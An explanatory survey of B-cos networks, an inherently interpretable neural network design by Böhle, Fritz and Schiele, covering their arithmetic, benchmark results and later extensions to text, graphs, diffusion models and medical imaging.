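# How other researchers have extended, applied and tested Moritz Böhle's B-cos networks

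## How B-cos networks work and what their authors released

B-cos networks are neural networks whose outputs split exactly into contributions from the parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image. Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele introduced them for image classification in *B-cos Networks* (2022). Böhle and Schiele worked at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and Fritz at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, both in Saarbrücken, Germany. The name comes from the design's central formula, which raises a cosine to a power B. Other researchers have since built versions for text, graphs and image generation, tried the networks on medical images and compared their explanations with those of rival methods.

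### Why ordinary predictions are hard to trace

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, called weights, adds up the products and usually adds a learned constant, called the bias. The result goes through a non-linear step, most often a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and then passes to the next layer. An image classifier ends with one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Training adjusts millions of weights at once to make these final scores correct, but it doesn't require the steps in between to be interpretable. Böhle and colleagues write on their project page that this lack of constraint makes it difficult to work out afterwards how a network arrived at a decision.

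Most explanation methods are post-hoc, meaning that they run a separate calculation on a finished network that wasn't designed to be explained. They usually produce an attribution, which scores how much each pixel counted towards the prediction. Integrated Gradients, for instance, adds up how strongly the logit reacts to each pixel as the image fades in from a blank one. GradCAM uses a late layer of the network and gives a coarser heat map. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how well it matches what people regard as the right evidence. A map can be plausible without being faithful, so a neat outline of a dog is a sign only of plausibility.

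A built-in explanation comes from the model's own arithmetic. Ordinary ReLU networks partly provide one, because for any single input x, the whole network equals a matrix multiplied by x, plus a constant, where both the matrix and the constant change with the input. But the matrix tends to look like noise to a human reader, and the constant, which combines all the bias terms, can't be assigned to any pixel. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, the longer sequel that a journal published in 2024, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that the constant accounted for most of the gap between the two highest-scoring classes in some small test networks that kept their bias terms. For those networks, an attribution map that leaves out the constant would miss most of the reason one class scored higher than the other.

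### The B-cos transform

The B-cos transform replaces the linear part of each unit. It has no bias term, and its formula is

output = (ŵ·x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the unit's weight vector rescaled to length 1, ŵ·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, and cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The exponent B sets how strongly the unit suppresses inputs that line up poorly with its weights. With B = 1 the second factor equals 1, leaving an ordinary linear unit with unit-length weights.

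Suppose the input x = (3, 4), which has length 5, goes to a unit with ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2. The sum of products is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, so the unit outputs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, where a linear unit would output 3. With B = 3, it would output 1.08. If ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) instead, it points in the same direction as x, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5 for any B. The first input contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 of that output, and the second contributes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

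Once x is known, the cosine is just a number, so each unit multiplies its input by a fixed set of weights: (0.6, 0) for the first unit above and (0.6, 0.8) for the second. The same holds for a whole layer, and a chain of matrix multiplications collapses into a single one. Suppose a second layer has one unit with ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and receives the two outputs (1.8, 5). The cosine is about 0.956 and the output about 4.86. Multiplying the two layers' effective weights together gives roughly (0.803, 0.612), and applying these to the original input gives contributions of 2.41 and 2.45, which again add up to 4.86. For a network of any depth

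output = W(x)x

where W(x) is the product of all the layers' effective weight matrices. This property is called dynamic linearity. The B-cos explanation of a class is the row of W(x) for that class, multiplied entry by entry with the input. Computing it takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Many post-hoc methods use a backward pass too; in a B-cos network that pass recovers the calculation itself.

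The split is exact only for the input it was computed from. If the 4 in the example is replaced with 0, the aligned unit outputs 1.08, not the 1.8 that the first input had contributed, because the cosine drops too. A contribution is a term in the sum that produced the output, and it does not predict how the output would change if part of the image were deleted. Tests that delete pixels therefore measure something slightly different.

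The cosine makes W(x) readable, which exactness alone would not do. A unit's output cannot exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that maximum only when the unit's weights point in the input's direction. Böhle and colleagues train the networks with a loss (the penalty that training minimises) that keeps falling as the logit of the correct class grows, so the weights move towards patterns typical of that class. They call this alignment pressure, and a higher B increases it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, they varied B in an otherwise fixed network. Accuracy rose from 93.5% at B = 1 to a peak of 93.8% at 1.25, then fell to 92.4% at 2.5, while the explanations grew visibly sharper and fell more often on the right part of the image. Most of the gain in readability came with little loss of accuracy, at least on this easy task.

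A black pixel has the value zero in all three colour channels, so it could never contribute to an output. B-cos networks therefore take six channels as input, the red, green and blue values and 1 minus each of them. Dark regions can then count as evidence, and the weights in W(x) can be turned back into colours and viewed as a picture.

### The original claims and the ImageNet figures

The two founding papers claimed that B-cos explanations are exact, that they locate the relevant part of an image better than post-hoc methods, and that B-cos networks are about as accurate as ordinary ones. Other groups have since tested all three claims.

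The exactness claim follows from the algebra only if the network has no bias terms, which are added constants. The 2022 models had no normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network and make training easier. In the journal paper, Böhle and colleagues added these layers, but first had to remove their bias terms. They also extended the design to vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other using attention. Attention fits the scheme unchanged because, for a given input, it too is a matrix multiplication. But ViTs also add a learned code for each patch's position, so part of the output comes from those codes rather than the image. Böhle and colleagues say that explanations in terms of the image alone are therefore incomplete, although they saw no harm to interpretability in their experiments.

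The same paper also shows that an exact explanation can still puzzle a reader. Some networks learned to use the image border as a substitute for the missing bias terms. They used the border to raise the logits of all classes, then used features of the object to lower the logits of the wrong classes. The explanations correctly showed this as a bright border unrelated to the object. The authors changed the training targets so that networks would use positive evidence instead, and the border faded from the explanations.

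Böhle and his co-authors tested the localisation claim with the grid pointing game, which they had used in 2021 for an earlier interpretable design, the CoDA Net. The test uses a mosaic of images from different classes, usually three by three. For each class, the score is the share of positive attribution that falls on that class's image. Evenly spread attribution would score 11% on a three-by-three grid and 25% on a two-by-two grid. They built 500 mosaics from the images that the network had classified correctly and with the most confidence.

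The game is useful because nobody has to draw the "right" region by hand, but it assumes that the network treats each tile much as it would treat the image alone. If a network drew on a neighbouring tile, a map that showed this accurately would lose points. The assumption is least safe for ViTs, where every patch can influence every other from the first layer on, so Böhle and his colleagues used two-by-two grids for them and slid the network across the mosaic in overlapping windows.

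On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, the 2022 paper compared four converted architectures with published ordinary versions. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 69.6% for VGG-11 but fell slightly for the others, from 73.3% to 71.7% for ResNet-34, from 74.4% to 73.3% for DenseNet-121 and from 77.3% to 75.4% for InceptionNet. Longer training brought DenseNet-121 back to 74.4%. Böhle and colleagues reported near-perfect localisation for the converted networks, which took up to 60% longer to train and run than ordinary networks of the same size.

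The journal paper covered many more architectures, and the table gives a selection. The ordinary networks' figures are calculated from the differences that the paper reports. All numbers are percentages, and "IG" stands for Integrated Gradients. ResNet, DenseNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the image. They were tested on three-by-three grids and the ViTs on two-by-two grids, so localisation scores are comparable only within each family.

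| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, B-cos | Localisation, B-cos explanation | Localisation, IG on the B-cos network | Localisation, IG on the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 90 rounds of training | 76.1 | 75.9 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-50, 600 rounds | 80.9 | 79.5 | 86.2 | 45.2 | 27.6 |
| DenseNet-121, 90 rounds | 74.4 | 73.6 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, 600 rounds | 82.5 | 77.5 | 69.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
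| ViT, tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.8 | 57.6 | 39.8 |
| ViT, base | 75.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
| ViT with convolutional stem, base | 76.8 | 77.1 | 86.5 | 57.9 | 42.0 |

The older convolutional B-cos networks and the larger B-cos ViTs are nearly as accurate as their ordinary versions, but the tiny ViT lost ten points and ConvNeXt-Tiny lost five. The authors attribute ConvNeXt-Tiny's loss to a training recipe that others had tuned specifically for ConvNeXt. They also trained ordinary convolutional networks without bias terms, and the gap closed or reversed in that comparison. This gives some information about where the loss comes from, but a user choosing between the two kinds of network would compare B-cos with the ordinary version at its best. Longer training raised the B-cos ResNet-50's accuracy but lowered its localisation.

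The localisation gains are large in every row. Even Integrated Gradients did better on B-cos networks than on ordinary ones, which suggests that the networks themselves are easier to explain. GradCAM was the strongest of the post-hoc methods, although it covers only the last part of a network and its maps are coarse. For the ViTs, adding a "stem" of four convolutional layers before the transformer improved localisation by about twelve points at the base size.

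### The code and the trained models

Böhle and colleagues published the first code with the 2022 paper, under the permissive BSD licence. It contains notebooks that reproduce the paper's plots and another that computes explanations for video frame by frame, to check that they stay stable as the scene moves. The code's page now directs visitors to a successor.

That successor is the library that Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe in *B-cos Networks v2*. It came out before the paper. An early page by Böhle and colleagues offers pretrained models and an online demo, with the note "Paper coming soon!" Users of PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks, can load a trained network in one line and call its explain() function to get both the prediction and the explanation. People who do not program can try the demo on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

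The list of pretrained models contains 26 B-cos networks, with about 5 million to 179 million parameters each, and eight ordinary ViTs for comparison. The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, but the weights derive from ImageNet, whose terms allow only non-commercial use. The authors leave it to users to check whether they are allowed to use the weights. The ViTs were added in version 0.1.0, according to the change log reproduced in Safety's *Bcos*, a page from a service that scans software packages for vulnerabilities. Version 0.1.2 made the convolutional models compatible with PyTorch's compiler, which is relevant to the earlier complaint about speed. By October 2026 the package had reached version 0.1.3, its eighth release.

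All of these networks still had to be trained from scratch, which takes a lot of computation and makes no use of the many good ordinary networks that already exist. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) starts from a trained ordinary network instead. Böhle and Schiele are co-authors, so the paper extends the original programme and is not an independent test of it. Unlike a B-cos network, an ordinary network has bias terms, computes plain sums of products (in effect B = 1, apart from the length of the weights) and takes three colour channels instead of six. B-cosification changes the layers to remove these differences, keeps the learned weights as a starting point and then fine-tunes the network, training it for a comparatively short time so that the weights can adapt to the new arithmetic.

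The researchers compared design choices for this conversion on both convolutional networks and ViTs. The converted networks matched B-cos networks trained from scratch in interpretability and often beat them in accuracy, with far less training. The interpretability comparison rests on the same grid pointing game, again with 500 mosaics, which is the localisation metric the group had favoured from the start.

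They then converted CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text and can sort pictures into categories it was never specifically trained on. Using limited data and computing power, they produced a version that remained competitive at this kind of sorting across a range of datasets. Because CLIP can compare an image with any phrase, the converted model's explanations aren't limited to a fixed list of classes. A tool in the release takes words such as "green" or "orange" and shows which pixels contributed to the match.

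The release includes converted versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and eight ViTs. It also includes two versions of a ResNet-50 CLIP, one fine-tuned on ImageNet and the other on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. The CLIP models' file names give their main settings as B = 2 and no bias terms. Around December 2025, the project's GitHub page had 30 stars (users' bookmarks) and no forks (copies developers make to modify a project). Those numbers are small, but they don't include people who only downloaded the weights.

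Published papers are a better guide to reuse. The B-cosification code builds on the v2 library. *B-cos GNNs*, by Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), also builds on it, to make networks for graphs. The three work at Saarland University and the German research centre DFKI, near the Max Planck institute, but did not co-write the founding papers. *On the Suitability of B-cos Networks for the Medical Domain*, by Rio-Torto, Gonçalves and colleagues in Portugal, applies the design to medical images and has no author from the original group. *DAVE*, by Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), tests a new attribution method on the B-cos ViTs from the journal paper. It is a collaboration between Jagiellonian University in Kraków and the Max Planck institute, and Schiele is a co-author.

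## Versions for language, graphs, image generation and concepts

When Böhle presented the first B-cos paper in 2022, he told CVPR Daily, the conference's magazine, that he also wanted to try making language and audio processing more interpretable. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted several pre-trained language models into B-cos networks in *B-cos LM*. None of the three founding authors took part, but the study comes from close to the original group. Rao works at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and co-wrote the B-cosification paper, and co-author Vera Demberg belongs to both the institute and Saarland University.

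### Converting a language model

The main experiments use BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. These models have learned general patterns of language from large amounts of text, and users then fine-tune them for a particular task, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The models split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding.

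Wang and colleagues first delete every bias term, including those in the attention and normalisation layers. They also delete the activation function in the prediction head, the part of the model that produces the class scores. In BERT this function is a tanh, which limits values to between −1 and 1, and they say such functions make explanations less local and numerically unstable. The activation functions deeper in the model can stay because they multiply each value by a factor that depends on the value itself, which fits dynamic linearity. The researchers then replace the linear layers with B-cos transforms that start from the old weights, and the model is ready for fine-tuning on the task.

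A token's contribution is its embedding multiplied by the matching part of W(x) for the predicted class. The embedding combines a code for the word with a code for its position, so the token scores cover the whole output, unlike explanations of B-cos ViTs in terms of the image alone. It also means that a word can score highly partly because of its position.

Here a single round of fine-tuning both teaches the task and adapts the weights, whereas the B-cosified image models had already been trained on their task. In the paper's first version, this fine-tuning took about 3,700 training steps to reach its best result on film reviews, compared with 7,300 for ordinary fine-tuning. Extra pre-training on general text after the conversion improved both accuracy and explanations, but the best such run took about 37,000 steps.

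### Accuracy and faithfulness on text

The three tasks were sorting news by topic (AG News), judging film reviews (IMDB) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). The first version of the paper used B = 1.5 for all three and reached 89.85% accuracy on IMDB. The final version lowered B to 1.25 for IMDB only, which raised accuracy there to 91.00%. Ordinary BERT reached 94.06%, so the converted model still makes about 50% more mistakes. Conversion lowered accuracy from 80.77% to 78.64% on HateXplain and by about one point on AG News.

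To measure faithfulness, the researchers masked the tokens that an explanation ranked highest, from the top 10% to the top 90% in steps of 10%, and recorded how far the model's confidence in its prediction fell. The average drop is called comprehensiveness, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the top tokens are kept and the rest are masked, so lower is better. As with deleted pixels, an exact decomposition doesn't guarantee a good score on either measure.

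B-cos explanations still did well, scoring 59.66 for comprehensiveness on HateXplain, against 44.86 for the best post-hoc methods on ordinary BERT. Wang and colleagues report an average lead of 14.63 points across the three datasets. That figure matches the results table in the first version of their paper, but the average from the revised table is 14.25.

Part of this lead comes from comparing two different models. A model that relies on a few words will lose more confidence when those words are removed, whichever method picked them out. LIME is a post-hoc method that fits a simple model to the predictions on many partly masked copies of a text. In the first version's table, it scored 13 to 19 points higher on B-cos BERT than on ordinary BERT. The B-cos explanations still beat the best post-hoc method on the same B-cos model by about nine points on average, which is a fairer estimate of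 what the explanation itself adds.

The same table shows that other explanation methods don't always work better on a B-cos language model. Integrated Gradients had worked better on B-cos networks than on ordinary ones for images, but a version of it for text had lower comprehensiveness on B-cos BERT than on ordinary BERT in all three tasks. So did Shapley sampling, which estimates each word's effect by adding words in many random orders.

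Masked text doesn't resemble what people write, so the researchers also adapted the grid pointing game. Their sequence pointing game joins two texts from different classes and measures how much of the positive attribution for each class falls on its own text. An explanation that ignores the class would score 50. B-cos explanations usually scored higher than the alternatives, with two exceptions among the comparisons with ordinary models. On IMDB, Shapley sampling on ordinary BERT scored 71.29, against 70.43 for B-cos. On AG News, DecompX, which tracks each token's share through the layers, scored 90.38 on ordinary RoBERTa, against 86.63 for B-cos.

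The final version adds a stronger baseline, Saloss, an earlier training method meant to make a transformer's explanations more faithful. With RoBERTa on HateXplain, Shapley sampling on the Saloss model reached a comprehensiveness of 55.80, compared with 51.33 for B-cos. DecompX on the Saloss model also scored slightly higher than B-cos in the pointing game on IMDB, by 74.41 to 74.05. The caption above these numbers describes B-cos explanations as consistently more faithful, but "usually" would be more accurate. B-cos BERT scored much higher than RGFS-SA, a model that first picks out a set of words and then classifies the text from them. Their comprehensiveness scores were 59.66 and 36.11 on HateXplain, the only dataset used for this comparison.

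On a set of film reviews, a B-cos explanation took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.76 for DecompX and 6.82 for LIME, and it needed at most an eighth of the memory.

For the human study, five students of computer science or computational linguistics rated explanations for 100 short texts, 50 each from AG News and HateXplain. They saw the B-cos explanation and three post-hoc ones in random order, and scored each from 1 to 5 for how easy it was to follow and how well it agreed with human reasoning. B-cos scored highest on both, and the differences were statistically significant. The study measured plausibility. The researchers told raters to prefer explanations with few irrelevant highlights, which suited B-cos because its explanations tend to concentrate on few words.

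### A high B and biased predictions

In the original image experiments, explanations kept getting sharper as B increased to 2.5, with a modest loss of accuracy. The results for text were different, as the table shows for B-cos BERT on HateXplain, averaged over three training runs.

| B | Accuracy (%) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Sequence pointing game |
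|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 78.57 | 55.09 | −4.25 | 69.75 |
| 1.25 | 79.23 | 58.99 | −5.71 | 77.26 |
| 1.50 | 78.10 | 59.64 | −5.47 | 77.79 |
| 2.00 | 77.48 | 54.44 | −6.69 | 76.79 |
| 2.50 | 73.55 | 27.11 | −5.47 | 77.25 |

Comprehensiveness peaks at B = 1.5 and then drops sharply. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to sparsity, because at high B a few tokens receive nearly all the attribution and the rest score close to zero. Comprehensiveness involves masking up to 90% of a text, so it depends on the ranking of nearly every token, and the order of scores near zero means little. The other two measures depend less on that order and don't drop sharply, so the peak near 1.5 is partly due to how comprehensiveness is measured.

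The model itself also got worse. About 60% of HateXplain's texts carry the toxic label, and at B = 2.5 the model labelled far too many texts toxic. It also gave more attribution to the markers at the start and end of each text, which carry no meaning. A model that tends to predict "toxic" whatever the words are will lose little confidence when the words are removed, which may also have lowered comprehensiveness.

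B-cos BERT also reacted more strongly to single words. Human annotators labelled 49% of the test texts containing "black" as toxic. Ordinary BERT labelled 53% of them toxic, and B-cos BERT labelled 60% toxic at B = 1, 57% at B = 1.5 and 74% at B = 2.5. The conversion thus raised the rate even at B = 1, where there is no alignment pressure, but the large jump came only at B = 2.5. At that setting, the model wrongly labelled a sentence about racism in America as toxic with 99.7% confidence. Replacing "blacks" with "whites" cut that to 6.8%.

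The explanation for that sentence put most of the attribution on "blacks", so a reader could have spotted the problem. A faithful explanation like this one exposes a bad decision but doesn't improve it. The authors advise care with B when the training data are biased, and they didn't see the same tendency to favour one label on balanced datasets.

Scores for single words have limits whatever the value of B. The word scores in "not good" tend to add up to a sensible total, but "good" itself scores positive in some reviews and negative in others. The authors also expect token scores to be less informative for tasks that need multi-step reasoning or outside knowledge.

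### Models that generate text

BERT-style models classify texts, whereas chatbots generate them by predicting one token after another. In the published abstract, Wang and colleagues describe their work on text-generating models as a first exploration. They limited it to GPT-2 small and the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, both much smaller than current chatbots. They set B to only 1.1, left the output layer unconverted and trained GPT-2 on 500,000 sentences of web text and Llama on 4 million.

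The tests measure how well an explanation identifies the words that should lead a model to prefer one continuation to another. In "Katherine can't help herself", for instance, the name is the evidence for "herself" over "himself". An explanation scores 1 if it ranks the known evidence first, 0.5 if it ranks it second, and so on. On nine sets of such grammar questions, B-cos averaged 0.756 for GPT-2, just ahead of the best rival, ALTI-Logit, at 0.739. For Llama, it averaged 0.697, against 0.620 for occlusion, which blanks out one word at a time.

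B-cos ranked first on only two of the nine sets with GPT-2 and four with Llama. On a set about words such as "ever", which normally need a negative or a question, its GPT-2 score of 0.457 was worse than the 0.612 for random guessing. The researchers took the figures for ALTI-Logit from an earlier paper that did not cover Llama, so the Llama comparison lacks the strongest competitor.

B-cos did better on a task where the model must work out who received an object. With GPT-2, it always ranked the evidence first, as did ALTI-Logit. With Llama, it scored 0.991, compared with 0.477 for occlusion. The converted GPT-2 still favoured the right name by almost the same margin as the original. In all these tests, grammar and the task's design determine the "right" evidence, so the tests measure how plausible the explanations are. They show that the conversion can work for text generators, but not yet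 how well it would work in a large one.

### Adding up neighbours in a graph

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network updates each node's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours, and after several rounds it pools the numbers from all the nodes to make a prediction. In May 2026 Groß and colleagues built a B-cos version of the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), an established design that adds up the neighbours' numbers.

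The explanation stays exact because the network combines nodes by summing them. If each node's current numbers equal a matrix multiplied by that node's input, the sum is W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + …, which equals one wide matrix multiplied by all the inputs stacked together. The next B-cos transform multiplies this sum by another matrix, so the result still has the form W(x)x. The researchers prove that this holds for any number of layers. For example, if a node has input (3, 0) and its neighbour has input (0, 4), their sum is (3, 4). The aligned unit from the earlier example turns this into 5, with 1.8 coming from the node and 3.2 from the neighbour.

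The algebra should also cover averages, since an average is a sum with fixed weights, but they tested only sums, leaving averages and attention for later. A bigger gap is that the explanations cover only the nodes, not the edges. When edges have features, such as the type of a chemical bond, the network adds them to the neighbours' numbers, so the node scores on these graphs don't add up to the full output.

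Three tests had a known right answer. Each BA-2Motif graph is a random graph with a small house or ring shape attached, and the network must tell which shape it is. For Di-Halo-Benzene, the researchers grafted a benzene ring with two halogen atoms onto other molecules, and the class depends on the halogen and the positions of its two atoms. MNIST-75sp turns handwritten digits into graphs of small image patches. The Jaccard scores in the table compare the true nodes with an equal number of the highest-ranked nodes. The score is the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in either, so 1 is a perfect match.

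| Test | B-cos | Integrated Gradients | GNNExplainer | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motif | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| MNIST-75sp | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

The researchers applied two post-hoc methods, Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer, to an ordinary GIN. GNNExplainer searches each graph for the edges that matter most to the prediction. GSAT builds its explanation into the model by learning during training which parts of a graph to ignore. B-cos explanations took about a millisecond per graph, roughly as long as GSAT's, while GNNExplainer's took around 300 milliseconds.

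Groß and colleagues point out that these scores measure plausibility, and they base their claim of faithfulness on the algebra. With digits, for example, the "right" nodes are the patches that contain ink, but a 3 differs from an 8 partly in where ink is missing. If a network used those gaps, an accurate explanation would lower its score.

The B-cos network's F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 0.72 on NCI1, a set of compounds screened against lung cancer, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary GIN. On MolHIV, which records whether molecules inhibit HIV, it was 0.73 compared with 0.79. GSAT's score fell less on both. On the digits, the B-cos network scored higher than the ordinary network, with 0.93 against 0.86, but another table in the same paper lists the ordinary network at 0.89 to 0.90, so the gain may be only three or four points. The comparison is also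 less certain because the researchers could not reproduce GSAT's published accuracy in their set-up and have not released their code.

The best B was higher for graphs than for text. At B = 1 the update steps are effectively linear, and the network scored only 0.581 on NCI1. At B = 2 it scored 0.703, and higher values slightly lowered performance on the chemical data. Graphs probably need a higher B because BERT keeps its other non-linear steps after conversion, whereas in the graph network B-cos transforms replace those steps too, so the non-linearity has to come from B. Agreement with the known motifs kept rising up to B = 3, so the most accurate setting again did not give the best-looking explanations.

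### Generated images, prototypes and concepts

In *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), Bernold and colleagues at ETH Zurich built a diffusion model partly from B-cos modules. Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise step by step, guided by a written prompt, and they sometimes ignore part of the prompt. The B-cos model's explanations show which regions of the image each word of the prompt influenced, which can help a user notice a word that had little effect. None of the team co-wrote the founding B-cos papers.

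Two methods explain a classification by pointing to training examples. SIC, from Christian Wachinger's group at the Technical University of Munich, compares a new image with typical examples of each class. Its B-cos layers trace each similarity score back to pixels. The group reports accuracy competitive with ordinary networks on dog breeds, everyday objects and chest X-rays. COMIX uses features from a B-cos network to match regions of an image with regions of training images. Its developers report more faithful explanations than those of rival methods on ImageNet. They include Mario Fritz, who co-wrote the original B-cos paper, so SIC is the more independent of the two.

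FaCT identifies the concepts a network detects in an image, such as a wheel or a patch of fur, whereas pixel maps show only where the evidence lies. It combines B-cos layers with a sparse autoencoder, a component that breaks a layer's signals down into a larger set of features, or concepts, only a few of which are active at once. Because the B-cos layers on either side are dynamically linear, the method can calculate how much each concept added to a class score and which pixels activated it. In a user study, people found these concepts easier to interpret than those from earlier methods. Schiele and Rao co-wrote the paper, so this evidence comes from the original group.

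## Trials in medical imaging

Doctors who use software to read medical images need a way to check its conclusions. If a network predicts pneumonia because of a label printed in the corner of an X-ray, an accurate map of its evidence should expose the mistake. Rio-Torto and colleagues note that GradCAM is among the most popular ways to produce such maps in medicine, mainly because it works with existing models without retraining. But they cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start.

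B-cos networks meet that demand in principle, but doctors may still be unable to read the maps, and the diagnosis may still be wrong. Apart from SIC's test on chest X-rays, the evidence comes mainly from three projects. All three used existing image collections, and none reached clinical use or measured whether the explanations improved doctors' diagnoses.

### Tissue samples and blood cells

In *B-Cos Aligned Transformers Learn Human-Interpretable Features*, Tran, Lahiani and colleagues (2024) built a B-cos Vision Transformer (ViT) for pathology. The team came mainly from Roche Diagnostics, Helmholtz Munich and Munich's universities, and none of them co-wrote the founding B-cos papers. They replaced every linear step of an ordinary ViT with a B-cos transform with B = 2, including those that produce the inputs to attention. They also replaced the ReLUs with MaxOut, in which each unit computes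 two B-cos transforms and passes on the larger result.

The researchers used three public datasets: small patches of colorectal tissue, 38 annotated slides of colon cancer, and pictures of single white blood cells. The networks had about 5 million or 22 million parameters. For the slides, they started from networks they had already trained on the tissue patches.

When trained from scratch, the B-cos networks were less accurate than ordinary ViTs. With the standard loss, the smaller B-cos network scored 91.1% on tissue patches, against 92.7% for the ordinary ViT, and 87.1% on blood cells, against 90.1%. On the slides, its accuracy was also lower, at 77.4% against 78.8%, but its F1 score was higher, at 61.0 against 57.1. Some classes in this dataset are much rarer than others, so the B-cos network may have done better on rare classes and worse on common ones. The paper's claim that it outperforms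 the ordinary ViT by up to 5% applies only to F1.

A B-cos version of the Swin Transformer, which compares patches within small windows, did better. Accuracy on tissue patches rose from 92.1% to 93.5%. On blood cells, F1 rose from 48.2 to 53.0 and accuracy was almost unchanged. Tran and colleagues suggest that the windows restore some of the assumptions about images built into convolutional networks.

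For the blind study, the researchers randomly chose 32 slide images and 56 blood cells. They drew two maps for each image, one showing the attention in the last layer and one from Transformer Attribution, a post-hoc method that combines attention with contributions from other parts of the network. They removed the labels, shuffled the maps and gave them to two experts, in histology (the study of tissue) and cytology (the study of cells). The experts ranked the networks by how well they focused on features that matter for diagnosis, such as cancer cells and nuclei. They ranked the B-cos ViT above the ordinary ViT, and the difference was statistically significant. They also ranked the B-cos Swin Transformer above its ordinary version.

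The result covers many images but relies on only two raters. The researchers also never read the contributions from W(x), so neither kind of map was a B-cos explanation. The study therefore supports the idea that B-cos layers change what a transformer attends to, but it did not test whether pathologists would find the exact explanations useful.

Tran and colleagues describe the B-cos networks as significantly more trustworthy, although the experts were judging plausibility. The ordinary ViT focused heavily on the edges of cells, and a third expert suggested that it might be relying on patterns specific to the dataset. If so, the maps that the experts disliked were useful because they revealed a real flaw in the model.

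### Four medical uses in the Porto study

Rio-Torto and colleagues in Porto tested the built-in explanations of B-cos networks. The original B-cos papers had measured only localisation, so the group added measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity from Quantus, an independent toolkit for evaluating explanations. On the released ImageNet networks, the original conclusions held on four of seven measures.

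They then trained ordinary and B-cos versions of DenseNet-121 on four kinds of medical image: skin lesions in seven classes, retinal photographs in five grades of diabetic damage, cervical cells at different stages of cancer, and chest X-rays with up to 22 labels. The table covers networks pretrained on ImageNet. Each entry gives the result for the ordinary network first and the B-cos network second. The explanation measures compare the best post-hoc method on the ordinary network with the B-cos explanation, in the same order.

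| Measure | Skin | Retina | Cervical cells | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 85.6 / 82.3 | 82.9 / 81.3 | 66.2 / 63.5 | 96.2 / 95.6 |
| F1 | 78.5 / 71.2 | 66.2 / 61.9 | 71.0 / 67.1 | 28.4 / 22.7 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 100.3 / 46.6 | 37.1 / 69.3 | 10.1 / 9.65 | 9.13 / 5.04 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.288 / 0.024 | 0.180 / 0.034 | 0.143 / 0.144 | 0.119 / 0.066 |
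| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 1.32 / 6.62 | 1.41 / 5.10 | 0.91 / 2.68 | 1.00 / 13.2 |
| Sparseness (higher is better) | 0.606 / 0.767 | 0.802 / 0.826 | 0.553 / 0.572 | 0.740 / 0.726 |
| Focus (higher is better) | 0.772 / 0.796 | 0.845 / 0.870 | 0.732 / 0.666 | 0.277 / 0.301 |

The authors call the loss of classification performance slight. The accuracy figures fit that description, but F1 fell by about 4 to 7 points. They label the accuracy column "(B)ACC", so it is unclear which figures are balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally.

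The B-cos networks took twice as long to train and needed about twice as much memory. The 2022 paper had reported up to 60% extra training time. Results also depended on the starting weights. B-cos networks that began from ImageNet B-cos weights, like those in the original release, reached 82.3% on skin images and 81.3% on retinal images. Those that started from an ordinary network already adapted to the same medical images reached 77.1% and 78.9%. These tests were done before Arya and colleagues published their more careful conversion method.

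Localisation was the clearest success. B-cos explanations scored higher on three of the four datasets in Focus, a mosaic test much like the grid pointing game. But the advantage depended on pretraining. When the networks were trained from scratch, B-cos explanations scored 0.585 on both the skin and retina datasets, against 0.707 and 0.695 for the best post-hoc methods on ordinary networks.

The chest X-rays also come with boxes that mark the diseased areas. B-cos explanations placed only 28.7% of their positive attribution inside the boxes, though this was about twice the 13.7% for GradCAM on the ordinary network. GradCAM on the B-cos network reached 23.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the network and one-third from the built-in explanation.

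The results for faithfulness are mixed. The selectivity test removes the most highly ranked parts of an image step by step and measures how much of the prediction remains, so lower scores are better. The authors write that B-cos explanations lost their advantage on skin and retinal images. Their table supports this for retinas and for skin networks trained from scratch, but on the pretrained DenseNets for skin, the B-cos explanation did much better, scoring 46.6 against 100.3.

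That gap should be interpreted cautiously, because the ordinary skin network scored 25.9 without pretraining and 100.3 with it. The measure evidently depends a lot on the network as well as the explanation. When both explanations came from the same pretrained B-cos DenseNet, a post-hoc method did better than the built-in one on every dataset except skin.

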